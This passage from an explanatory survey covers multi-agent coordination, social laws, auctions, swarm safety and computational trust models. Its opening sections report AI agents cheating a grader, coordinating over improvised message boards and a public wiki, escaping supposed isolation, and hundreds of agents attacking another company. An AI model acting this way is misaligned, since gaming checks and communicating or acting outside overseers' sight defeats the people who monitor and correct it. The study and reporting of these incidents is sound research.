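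Evidence from the times of day when agents posted is also mixed. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research that found posting peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people often triggered posts. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) found only a modest rise, between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC, when it is night in most of North America. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) concludes that posting was mostly automated.

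The disagreement is partly about what counts as prompting. An owner can write a post, tell an agent to post now, or give it a personality and leave it running. The timing of posts offers some evidence that an owner told an agent to post, but none that an owner gave it a personality. Automated posting can also follow a person's plan closely. Li found four accounts that had produced almost a third of all comments, nearly all on one day, and attributed them to a single operator's scripts.

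### What the groups needed, and what was foreseeable

| Case | Shared channel | Common problem | Underlying models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's mathematicians | Library that published accepted work | Same 71 problems, with credit for the first solver | One |
| Vaid's coding teams | Record of colleagues' work | A test that no correct code could pass | Mostly one |
| OpenAI's agents | Message board that agents improvised | Many impossible tasks and a shared wish for credit | About 95% one model |
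| Moltbook | Public forum | None | Owners' choice, mostly unknown |

Baronchelli suggests in *AI: the swarm is here* that lasting memory, a shared objective and an environment that agents can write to may be enough for coordination in some settings. Moltbook kept a lasting record that agents could write to but had no shared objective, and its agents showed little sustained cooperation. In Li's data, accounts returned each other's comments in about 1 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks. The lack of cooperation fits Baronchelli's suggestion, but Moltbook differed from the other cases in many ways.

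None of these cases shows whether a mixture of models would have slowed the spread of misbehaviour. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of the same model, but DeepMind's agents shared a model and still split between cheating and protest.

The start of cheating in a group like DeepMind's was foreseeable. If each agent cheats independently with a probability of 7 per cent, the rate for lone agents in Vaid's experiments, the chance that at least one of 100 cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁰⁰, or 99.9 per cent. Even at 1 per cent each, it is 63 per cent. The library's design then made copying likely. No one could have predicted from those figures that 24 agents would object.

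The July incident had precedents. Researchers told METR that OpenAI's models had been improvising message boards since at least May. Clark recounts that in mid-June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers to a task. Baronchelli and 21 co-authors had warned in January that groups of agents might coordinate with little oversight, but their concern was political manipulation. By July, OpenAI had good reason to expect unauthorised communication, but much less reason to expect that hundreds of agents would use it to attack another company.

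## Can a group be steered without commanding its members?

A designer who cannot direct every agent can still decide which messages agents may exchange, which actions they can take and what reward each action brings. Jennings proposed three remedies of this kind for the two drawbacks of agent systems. Designers can use interaction protocols whose properties they can analyse formally, fix the organisation in advance, or limit what agents may interact about and with whom.

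In the factory where parts negotiate with machines, a protocol called the Contract Net could replace open-ended bargaining. A part's agent announces a job, each machine agent that can do it may send one bid, and the best bidder gets the job. With five machines, each exchange takes at most 11 messages (five announcements, five bids and one award). A fixed organisation might tie each machine to one type of part, and a limit on interaction might stop parts from negotiating with each other.

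Jennings objected that all three remedies also limit the power of the agent-based approach. The factory agents were useful because they could make new arrangements when a machine broke down, which a part tied to one machine cannot do. He hoped for a theory that would predict an organisation's behaviour from its roles, rules and dependencies, without examining each agent, but he only outlined one.

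### Traffic laws for robots

In the early 1990s, researchers at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, used this example to propose a social law, a set of restrictions that every programmer accepts in advance. If all robots keep to the right of a path, for example, no two meet head-on. The paper rejected two extremes. A single programmer could write all the programs, but might have to revise them whenever a robot joined or left. Robots could instead resolve each conflict as it arose, by negotiating or by appealing to a supervisor, but there might be too many conflicts to handle.

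A law that banned all movement would also prevent collisions. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore call a law "useful" only if every agent can still get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to choose from.

One of their laws governs robots on a square grid, such as the aisles of a warehouse. Each robot starts its lap near the bottom right corner and crosses to the top left corner by any shortest route. It then returns along the top row and down the right-hand column, and the crossing robots must keep that row and column clear. Every step of a shortest route brings a robot one step closer to the top left corner. A robot that set out three steps before another is therefore always three steps closer, so the two can never be on the same square.

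The robots don't need sensors or messages for this; they only have to follow the law. But their trips can take longer. On a 100 × 100 grid, a robot alone could reach any point within 198 steps, while under the law it may need about 400, because it has to wait for the next lap if its destination is behind it. Under an even simpler law, which makes every robot snake through the whole grid, a trip can take 10,000 steps.

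Robots that can sense their immediate neighbours can follow a more flexible law, with one-way lanes and a first-come, first-served rule at junctions. On an *n* × *n* grid with few robots for its size, a trip that would take a robot *t* steps alone takes at most about *t* + 2*n* steps under this law.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states an agent can be in. But designers need to solve the problem only once, and it becomes tractable if the agents have a suitably modular structure. Where several useful laws exist, *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) suggests choosing by minimality (forbidding as little as possible) and simplicity (demanding little of the agents' abilities).

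### When agents can break the rules

These guarantees assume that every agent obeys. Southey's *An Analysis of Social Laws in the Presence of Rogue Agents* tested the flexible traffic law by adding one rule-breaker to eight obedient robots on a 48 × 48 grid, in simulations of 10 million steps each. With no rule-breaker, each robot reached about 63,400 destinations.

A robot that moved at random barely changed that number, but each obedient robot had about 6,000 collisions. A robot that kept stopping and restarting reduced the number of destinations the others reached by about 4 per cent. A robot that parked in a four-way junction stopped all traffic within 300 steps, because the law required the others to wait for it and did not let them go around.

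The most awkward case was a polite cheat, a robot that took the shortest route to its destination but used the traffic law to predict where nearby robots could move next, and avoided those squares. It caused no collisions and reached about 314,000 destinations, nearly five times as many as an obedient robot. The law had made the other robots predictable, which benefited the cheat most.

Researchers who study norms, the rules that agents ought to follow, distinguish two ways to get agents to comply. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes them as regimentation, which makes a forbidden act impossible, and enforcement, which relies on monitoring and sanctions. Regimentation is possible where every action passes through something the designer controls. For example, an online marketplace can refuse a late bid regardless of which program sent it. It is harder to regiment a robot's movements if someone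 else built the robot.

Under enforcement, agents can still break a rule, but penalties are meant to make doing so unprofitable. Suppose breaking a rule earns an agent 10, and a monitor catches one violation in five. The fine must then exceed 50 to deter an agent that weighs gains against expected losses. The fine must also be collectable, which is difficult if the agent can leave. DeepMind's mathematics agents had a rule against bypassing the grader, but nothing detected violations during the run, so the expected penalty was zero.

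According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), special agents with the power to fine or exclude others can do the monitoring, or the members can do it themselves. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies monitoring by members among language-model agents that compete for a limited total reward. Agents can report each other, and an agent that is removed earns nothing from then on. The simplest version removes everyone who is reported, which gives competitors a reason to make false reports. The paper also explores more robust versions.

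Sanctions also may not affect language models as intended. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that classic research on norms assumes the experimenter designed how the agents make decisions. An experimenter who programs an agent to weigh fines knows that it will do so. But the mechanism that makes a language model follow a norm may be unknown, so experimenters have to measure how the model responds to a fine.

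### Making honesty profitable

In mechanism design, a branch of game theory, the designer looks for rules under which self-interested agents do best by behaving as the designer wants. Jennings mentioned it as a source of protocols that designers can analyse. A standard example is the second-price (Vickrey) auction, in which bids are secret and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

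Suppose a part's agent values a slot on a machine at 70. The table shows the agent's gain (the value of the slot minus the price) if it bids honestly, too high or too low.

| Highest rival bid | Bids 70 | Bids 90 | Bids 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

An agent never does worse by bidding its true value, here 70, than by bidding any other amount. Its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so a lower bid cannot reduce the price and can only lose the agent a slot worth buying. A higher bid only adds wins at prices above 70, which is more than the slot is worth to the agent. The agent therefore doesn't need to predict its rivals' bids, and the slot goes to whoever values it most. If winners paid their own bids, each agent would want to bid below its true value, by an amount that depended on its guesses about the others.

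This argument assumes that bidders act separately. Suppose three agents value the slot at 70, 60 and 30. If all bid honestly, the first wins and pays 60. If the second agrees to stay out, the first pays only 30, and the two can share the 30 they saved. The second agent has no reason to break the agreement, since the first still bids 70 and outbidding it would mean paying 70 for a slot worth 60. The agent that values the slot most still gets it, but the seller receives half as much.

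The argument also applies only to an auction held once. If two agents each value a daily slot at 70 and bid honestly every day, the winner pays 70 and neither agent gains anything. If they take turns staying out, each gains 70 every other day. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied learned to keep prices high without communicating, so bidding programs might also learn to take turns.

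Agents that learn by trial and error might also fail to discover that honest bidding is best. Bids of 70 and 90 have different results only when the highest rival bid falls between them, so the agents get few chances to notice the difference.

Finally, the agent needs to know what the slot is worth on its own. A part that must visit two machines may have no use for one slot without the other. If it bids honestly for them in separate auctions, it can win only one and pay for a slot it can't use.

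### Measuring the group and adjusting it

All of these rules are fixed in advance. Organic Computing, the German research initiative that pursued controlled emergence, adds a layer that can intervene while the system runs. An observer measures the group and compares the result with set limits, and a controller changes the agents' settings if the group goes outside them. *Trustworthy organic computing systems* (Steghöfer, Kiefhaber and colleagues, 2010) describes the principle as restricting behaviour and reconfiguring the system when it no longer works within those restrictions.

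The example of the 100 agents that swung between two servers because of outdated load figures shows how this might work. Suppose an observer reads the current load on server A, and a controller steps in when the load goes below 40 or above 60. At step 4 the load is 39.4, so the controller cuts the share of agents that reconsider their choice of server at each step from 10 to 2 per cent. The load then falls to 37, compared with 28.7 without the controller, is back above 40 at step 10 and then swings between about 45 and 55.

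The controller never assigns agents to servers. But it reacts only after the load has left the limits, so it doesn't prevent that from happening. It also has to stop intervening at the right time. If it restored the old setting at step 10, the load would pass 60 four steps later.

Whether this brings back central control depends on how the layer is built. *Self-Organisation and Emergence in MAS* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2006) calls a system strongly self-organising if it reorganises without any central control, and weakly self-organising if the reorganisation comes from central control or planning inside it. A single observer and controller for the whole group would make it weakly self-organising at best.

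The layer in the server example needs only one total and changes only one setting, so it falls far short of full central control. But as with a central controller, the group depends on one component that can fail or be attacked, and someone must have the authority to change the agents' settings. Giving each part of the group its own controller would avoid the single point of failure, but those controllers could then interact in unexpected ways.

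In an open system, nobody has the authority to command the agents, but a controller can still act on something they share. The random rejection of requests and the pause in E-Mini trading are both examples.

### A safety process for robot swarms

Anyone who wants to put a swarm of robots in a public place needs evidence that these methods have worked. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *AERoS* that existing international standards cover individual robots but not hazards that arise from the swarm. They propose a six-stage process adapted from guidance on the safety of machine learning. Their example is a cloakroom where robots store and return jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

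| Stage | What the developers do | In the cloakroom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scope | Identify hazards and describe the system and its surroundings | Robots could block a critical path |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn hazards into measurable limits, then review them | Fewer than 10 per cent of robots stationary outside the delivery site at any time |
| 3. Data | Decide what robots can sense and share, and what tests must cover | Robots exchange data within 5 metres; tests include slopes and communication faults |
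| 4. Behaviour | Design rules for individual robots and test the resulting group behaviour | Lower top speeds may keep collisions within the limit |
| 5. Verification | Check the behaviour against each safety requirement | Simulate motor faults; use a probabilistic model to study how long robots stand still |
| 6. Deployment | List expected differences between tests and reality, then test the real system | Try the robots in a closed storage area, with a way to shut them all down |

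Each stage also adds to a written safety argument that links claims to evidence, and developers return to earlier stages when they find problems.

The process's most useful feature is that it sets limits for the group as well as for individual robots. One requirement keeps each robot below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest, and a robot with suitable sensors can check this itself. Another limits how many robots can be stationary at once. A robot counts as stationary after 10 seconds without moving, and must move at least every 100 seconds. A robot that pauses for 20 seconds therefore breaks no individual rule, but in a swarm of 100, ten robots doing so at once exceed the group's limit.

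The evidence for AERoS is thin so far. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues tested all but one of them in a simulated 4-by-4-metre laboratory, far smaller than a venue for thousands of guests. They note that the process still needs a complete worked example and does not yet cover robots that learn. It also depends on developers knowing how every robot in the swarm works.

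### Does size make a swarm robust?

Some of the cloakroom requirements concern broken robots. For instance, when half of the swarm has motor faults, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10 per cent. The chance that every robot fails matters only if a single working robot can do the job. For ten robots that each fail independently with probability 0.1, that chance is one in ten billion. The common belief that swarms are robust because they have robots to spare might make the requirement seem achievable even when the job needs more than one working robot.

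Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested ten small robots that had to move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could tell whether the beacon's light reached it but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade did, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon. The method worked only with at least five robots.

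The researchers then made robots fail in one of two ways. A completely dead robot was just an obstacle. A robot whose motors failed but whose signals still worked held the swarm back more, because the others kept moving to stay near it. The table shows how long the rest of the swarm took to get away, averaged over ten runs for each condition.

| Failure | Average time (seconds) | Standard deviation |
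| --- | --- | --- |
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 | 174 |
| One robot dead | 387 | 132 |
| Two robots dead | 453 | 172 |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 | 417 |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 | Swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

One robot that failed completely made little difference relative to the variation between runs. One robot with failed motors more than doubled the time, and two such robots stopped the swarm in four out of ten runs. Compared with that result, the cloakroom requirement for motor faults in half of the swarm looks very demanding.

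Bjerknes and Winfield used a model to estimate what would happen in larger swarms. A larger swarm has further to travel before it is clear of a failed robot, and it also moves more slowly. Together, these effects make the escape time proportional to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds per robot. Meanwhile, more robots means more failures per hour. The model assumes that each robot fails once every eight hours on average, that every failure is of the anchoring kind, and that a swarm can cope if no more than 10 per cent of its robots fail during the escape time. Their formula gives these results:

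| Robots | Escape time (minutes) | Failures expected in that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Chance of coping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 15 | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 147 | 26 | 10 | Almost zero |

Doubling the swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate but roughly quadruples the number that occur. If the robots were more reliable and failed only once every 24 hours, a swarm of 70 would do about as well as the swarm of 20 in the table.

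Only the ten-robot results come from real robots. The eight-hour figure comes from a study of other machines, and the 10 per cent threshold is an extrapolation from the small swarm. The exact size at which a swarm becomes unreliable is therefore uncertain, but the experiment still refutes the idea that adding robots automatically makes a swarm more robust. That idea may still hold for tasks that each robot can do alone.

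Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need something like an immune system, which finds faulty members and deals with them. A simple response is to shut a faulty robot down completely, which stops it from holding the others back but leaves it as an obstacle. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) simulated up to 20 robots carrying items through corridors and found that robots that shut down could block a corridor entirely. O'Keeffe's alternative compares each robot's behaviour with that of the others and sends robots back to base for maintenance when they start to deteriorate. This did at least as well as shutting robots down in almost all the cases tested.

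### Who sets the rules?

All these methods need someone who can set the rules, whether a traffic designer, an auctioneer or the owner of a swarm. They also need agents that cannot or will not break those rules. O'Keeffe's robots return to base because they are programmed to, but a robot from another owner might keep working until it broke down in a corridor.

A barrier can stop agents from breaking a rule unless they find a way around it, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did. Making agents unwilling to break a rule works only if they have something to lose, such as a deposit, future business or a good reputation. In an open system, the owner of a server or an exchange can set rules for whatever passes through it, but not for what the agents do elsewhere.

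## How does an agent calculate whom to trust?

An agent that has to judge others for itself can draw on its own past dealings with them, other agents' reports, and clues such as their role or the references they offer. Since the early 1990s, researchers have devised formulas that turn this evidence into a number. The formulas differ mainly in which evidence they use and how quickly they respond to new events.

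### Marsh's formula

In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) set out to give programs a way to calculate trust. Designers at the time generally assumed that agents would behave well, which is reasonable in a laboratory but not among strangers.

Most of the ideas in Marsh's work came from social science. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had described a trusting choice as taking a path that may turn out well or badly, depending on what another person does. Deutsch also required the possible harm to exceed the possible benefit, a condition that Marsh dropped. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann saw trust as a way to act, always at some risk, in a world too complex to analyse fully. The sociologist Bernard Barber distinguished trust in someone's competence from trust that they will put others' interests first, and warned that trust earned in one role may not carry over to another.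 Partway through the work, Marsh found that Diego Gambetta had already treated trust as a subjective probability, with a threshold for cooperation that varies with the person and the stakes.

Marsh's agents have three kinds of trust. Basic trust is an agent's general disposition, general trust is its attitude to one other agent, and situational trust is its attitude to that agent in a particular task. The scale runs from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1 because trusting someone blindly involves no judgement about them. To decide whether to cooperate, an agent compares two quantities:

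Situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

Cooperation threshold = importance × perceived risk / (perceived competence + general trust)

The agent cooperates if its situational trust exceeds the threshold. Suppose a shop's agent is considering the same courier for a paperback and for a passport, with these invented values:

| | Paperback | Passport |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility | 0.5 | 0.9 |
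| Importance | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| General trust in the courier | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Perceived competence | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Perceived risk | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Situational trust | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Cooperation threshold | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Decision | Use the courier | Don't use the courier |

An agent calculates general trust from similar situations in the past, and how it uses them depends on its temperament. If its earlier trust values were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, an optimist takes the highest, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the average, 0.6.

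Marsh wanted a theory that would be "obviously wrong rather than imprecise", and listed many of its faults. For example, when utility and trust are both −1, they multiply to give a situational trust of +1. The threshold becomes infinite if competence and trust sum to zero. Another fault is that importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out and affects the decision only when it is zero. It does affect the decision in Marsh's alternative formula for urgent tasks, which divides by importance in the threshold.

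More basically, nothing ties the numbers to evidence. The formula does not specify how many good deliveries should raise general trust from 0.6 to 0.7, and no later event could show that 0.7 was wrong.

### Counting successes and failures

Later researchers mostly treated trust as an estimated probability. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2006) gives an agent a separate trust value for each kind of promise it makes. A courier, for example, has one value for delivering on time and another for keeping an address private.

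Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, estimate such a probability from a simple count. Suppose a courier succeeds with some unknown probability p, the same each time. Before any dealings, the agent treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then sees r successes and s failures. For any given p, the probability of that sequence is

pʳ(1 − p)ˢ

By Bayes' theorem, each value of p is now plausible in proportion to this quantity. The resulting curve is a beta distribution, and its average is the agent's estimate:

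Estimate = ∫ p × pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp / ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. A standard result is that ∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, which turns the top into (r + 1)! s! / (r + s + 2)! and the bottom into r! s! / (r + s + 1)!. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

Estimate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

In effect, the agent adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. A stranger therefore gets a score of 0.5, and a single success raises it to 0.67 instead of 1.

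A courier with eight successes and two failures gets 9/12 = 0.75. One with 80 successes and 20 failures gets 81/102 = 0.79. The estimates are close, but the second is much more certain. The standard deviation of the beta distribution is 0.12 for the first courier and 0.04 for the second. The chance that the true probability lies within 0.1 of the estimate is 58 per cent for the first and about 99 per cent for the second. An agent that keeps only the estimate loses this information, so many trust models store the counts or a separate measure of confidence.

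The counts need not be whole numbers. If a parcel arrives intact but a day late, Jøsang and Ismail let the customer record half a success and half a failure. They also suggest giving valuable transactions more weight, so that a hundred delivered paperbacks do not outweigh one lost passport.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a success, how much weight to give it and what to assume about strangers. Bergstra and Burgess argue that these choices matter, and are partly a question of policy, because agents usually have too little evidence to estimate reliability properly. The starting assumption accounts for half of the evidence when only two deliveries are on record, but hardly affects the result when there are a thousand.

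### Forgetting old evidence

The beta estimate assumes that p never changes. Suppose the courier with 80 successes and 20 failures now fails ten times in a row. If its success rate were still 0.8, the chance of this would be about one in ten million, so something has almost certainly gone wrong. But the estimate only falls from 0.79 to 81/112 = 0.72.

Jøsang and Ismail discount old evidence. At each new interaction, the agent multiplies its counts of good and bad results by a factor such as 0.9 and then adds the new result. With a factor of 0.9, the latest result counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, and the one before that as 0.81. These weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however long the record gets.

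If the discount applies from the start and the courier's failures are evenly spread, its first 100 deliveries count as about eight successes and two failures. The table shows what happens when the courier starts failing every delivery.

| Failures in a row | Estimate without discounting | Estimate with a factor of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
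| 5 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

Discounting from the beginning matters. If the agent had kept the full counts of 80 and 20 and applied the factor only during the ten failures, its estimate would still be 0.67.

Discounting makes the estimate respond faster but also makes it less stable. If the courier succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the undiscounted estimate converges on 0.8, while the discounted one averages 0.75 and keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The discounted estimate for a courier that never fails cannot rise above 11/12, or about 0.92, because the agent never has more than the equivalent of ten observations.

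A smaller decay factor makes these effects stronger. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives an example with a factor of 0.5. After five successes, the discounted estimate is 0.75 and the undiscounted estimate is 0.86. One failure then lowers the discounted estimate to 0.50 and the undiscounted estimate to 0.75. Whether such a large response to one failure is justified depends on how often agents of this kind change.

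To study this, ElSalamouny and colleagues modelled an agent that switches between hidden states, each with its own success rate. Their main example has four states, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. After each interaction, the agent stays in its current state with some probability and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. They derived a formula for the long-run average squared error of the beta estimate. The table gives the square root of this error for their example, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true chance of success in the next interaction.

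| Chance of staying in the same state | Error without discounting | Error with a factor of 0.9 | Error with a factor of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Discounting old evidence helps when agents change occasionally. If an agent never changes, discounting is a mistake because all the evidence remains relevant. Discounting is also a mistake if the agent changes so often that its current state doesn't help predict the next one, as in the first row, because the long-run average is then the best available forecast. Between these extremes, the best discount factor depends on how often the agent changes, which the observing agent usually doesn't know.

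ElSalamouny and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of using a factor of 1 − 1/m if behaviour tends to stay the same for about m interactions. By this rule, a factor of 0.9 suits an agent whose behaviour changes roughly every ten interactions. But they point out that the rule gives no method for estimating m. They prefer models that represent the hidden states directly, which would let an agent learn how often its partners change as well as how they behave.

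### Asking other agents

In a large open system, an agent may never deal with the same partner twice, so it needs witness reports. If all the witnesses are honest and have separate experiences, the agent can add their counts to its own. For example, if it has seen 8 successes and 2 failures, and a witness reports 20 more successes, the totals are 28 successes and 2 failures, which gives an estimate of (28 + 1)/(30 + 2) = 0.91.

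An agent that adds up counts from several reports will overcount if they describe the same events. If one witness reports 20 deliveries and two others repeat that report, the agent counts 60. Jøsang and Ismail therefore assume that reports are independent, which is hard for the agent to check.

They also give less weight to reports from witnesses with a poor or short record. Suppose a listener credits a witness with eight successes and two failures, and the witness reports 80 successes and 20 failures for a courier. Their formula reduces this report to about 3.0 successes and 0.8 failures. If the witness had 1,000 successes and no failures, the same report would count as about 73 successes and 18 failures.

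This scheme can mislead because it judges an agent's honesty as a witness by its record as a business partner. A courier that delivers on time may still have good reason to disparage its competitors. TRAVOS, a trust model from 2006, instead judges a witness's report by how the listener's own dealings turned out with agents that the witness had previously described in similar terms.

TRAVOS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, for example five. Suppose a witness reports 18 successes and 2 failures, which gives an estimate of 19/22 = 0.86, in the top interval from 0.8 to 1. The listener looks up all the witness's earlier reports in that interval and counts the successes and failures in its own dealings with the agents they recommended. From these counts it calculates a new beta distribution. The share of this distribution between 0.8 and 1 is the weight given to the witness's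 report.

The listener then moves the reported distribution towards the one it would use for a total stranger, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. With a weight of 0.4, for instance, the mean and standard deviation each move 60 per cent of the way to those values. Finally, the listener converts the result back into counts and adds them to its own.

| What followed the witness's earlier reports of this kind | Weight | What a report of 18 successes and 2 failures counts as |
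| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 successes, 1 failure | 0.94 | 14.0 successes, 1.8 failures |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 0.38 | 1.8 successes, 0.6 failures |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.01 | Less than 0.1 of each |

An agent can use this method without knowing why a witness is inaccurate. A liar, an incompetent observer and an honest customer with unusual needs all lose influence if their reports don't match the listener's experience. The method is demanding, as the middle row shows. That witness's recommendations worked out eight times in ten, but ten cases are too few to establish that the true rate is above 0.8.

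In TRAVOS, an agent also consults witnesses only when its own experience leaves it too uncertain. An agent that wants to be 95 per cent sure of being within 0.1 of the truth would ask about the courier with ten deliveries on record, but not about the one with 100. The weakness is that an agent needs many dealings to learn which witnesses are accurate, and a new agent has had none. A witness can also build up an accurate record before it starts to lie.

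### Roles and references

Two other models from the same period, ReGreT (2001) and FIRE (2004), add kinds of evidence an agent can use even when it has no experience or witnesses.

ReGreT combines an agent's direct experience of a target with a social dimension, which includes witness reports, the reputation of the target's associates, and a default value for the target's role or group. An employee of a respected firm therefore starts with a fairly good reputation. ReGreT also calculates a general reputation from specific ones. For example, an agent might judge sellers by giving quality a weight of 50 per cent, price 30 per cent and prompt delivery 20 per cent. A seller that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on these gets 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67. An agent that needs faster delivery would give it more weight and might reject the same seller.

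FIRE, the model that Huynh developed, uses four sources. They are direct experience, rules about roles (such as "agents of my own company are usually reliable"), witness reports, and certified references, which past partners sign and the target presents itself. FIRE rates agents on a scale from −1 to +1 and takes a weighted average, in which each source counts according to a fixed weight and the reliability of its evidence. Here is an example with invented values:

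| Source | Rating | Fixed weight | Reliability | Combined weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct experience | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Role | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Witnesses | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Certified references | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The weighted ratings add up to 1.44 and the combined weights to 3.0, so the overall rating is 0.48. If the agent had no direct experience and could find no witnesses, it would rely on the other two sources, and the rating would be 0.76/1.2 = 0.63.

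In this example, the target looks better when less is known about it. Certified references are the easiest evidence to get because the target supplies them, but it will leave out its unhappy customers. Giving references a low fixed weight reduces this bias only when the agent also has better evidence. The weights are also a matter of judgement, as in Marsh's formula.

### Reputation without a central record

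A listener using TRAVOS needs its own history with each witness. In a network with thousands of members, most witnesses are strangers too, so the listener has to ask other members about the witnesses, then ask about those members, and so on. EigenTrust, a system designed for file-sharing networks, calculates trust from these chains of opinions.

*A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (Aldini, 2016) summarises the steps. Each agent scores every download as +1 if it was satisfactory and −1 if it was not, then adds up the scores for each partner. It sets any negative totals to zero and divides each total by the sum of them all, so that its trust in the others adds up to 1.

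Suppose agent A has had equally good results from B and C, and splits its trust equally between them. B trusts only A. C splits its trust equally between A and B. To find out how far to trust everyone, each agent weights the opinions of others by how much it trusts them, and then repeats the process with the new scores. An agent's new score is therefore the sum of what the others pass on to it:

A = B + C/2

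B = A/2 + C/2

C = A/2

If all three start with a score of 1/3, the scores develop as follows.

| Round | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.333 | 0.229 |
| Limit | 4/9 = 0.444 | 3/9 = 0.333 | 2/9 = 0.222 |

The limit satisfies all three equations, and in this network the agents reach it whatever scores they start from. A ranks first because it has all of B's trust and half of C's. Bergstra and Burgess propose a similar definition of community trust that gives more weight to the votes of trusted agents. Each agent needs only the scores of the agents that have dealt with it, so the agents can do the calculation themselves by exchanging messages.

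These scores are shares of a fixed total, not probabilities, so A's score of 0.44 does not mean that 44 per cent of its files are good. A network of excellent agents and a network of mediocre ones could produce identical scores. Dividing by the total also removes information about how much evidence there is. B's complete trust in A has the same effect whether it is based on a thousand good downloads or one.

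The calculation can also fail. Suppose two more agents, D and E, trust only each other, and A gives a tenth of its trust to D and splits the rest equally between B and C. Some of A's score flows to D in every round, and none comes back. After enough rounds, D and E hold nearly all of the score, even though A is the only other agent that trusts either of them, and it trusts D only slightly.

EigenTrust prevents this with pre-trusted agents, a few members that everyone agrees to trust from the start. In each round, a fixed share of the total score goes directly to them, and the rest follows the members' opinions. If A is pre-trusted and the share is 20 per cent, A ends up with 0.44, B with 0.22 and C with 0.16, while D and E together get 0.18. Pre-trusted agents also give newcomers someone to trust before they have dealt with anyone, and they ensure that the scores converge.

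This makes the choice of pre-trusted agents important. In the original network of three, pre-trusting C with the same 20 per cent share would raise its score from 0.22 to 0.35 and move it from last place to second, without any change in how anyone behaved. EigenTrust has no central record, but the list of pre-trusted agents is still a central element, because someone has to choose it and everyone else has to accept the choice. If agents on the list start to misbehave, the fixed share still raises their scores.

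### Reliability records for language-model agents

Trust models have so far had little influence on systems built from language models. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) lists trust and reputation among the established concepts from multi-agent research that current AI agents lack.

*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) revives the idea for teams in which a central language model has to choose among answers from several peer models. In the main experiment, one peer was good at mathematics, one at answering questions from retrieved documents and one at programming. The central model often couldn't check an answer itself, for example because it had no access to the documents.

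Σ-Mem keeps a record for each peer and updates it when an outside source reveals whether the peer's answer was correct. Old results lose weight by a constant factor, as in the beta system. The new element is how it handles different kinds of task. Earlier models kept separate counts for categories fixed in advance, whereas Σ-Mem represents every question as a direction in a mathematical space, with similar questions pointing in similar directions. The simplest way to read a peer's record for a new question is

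Score = sum over past answers of (age weight × result × similarity²)

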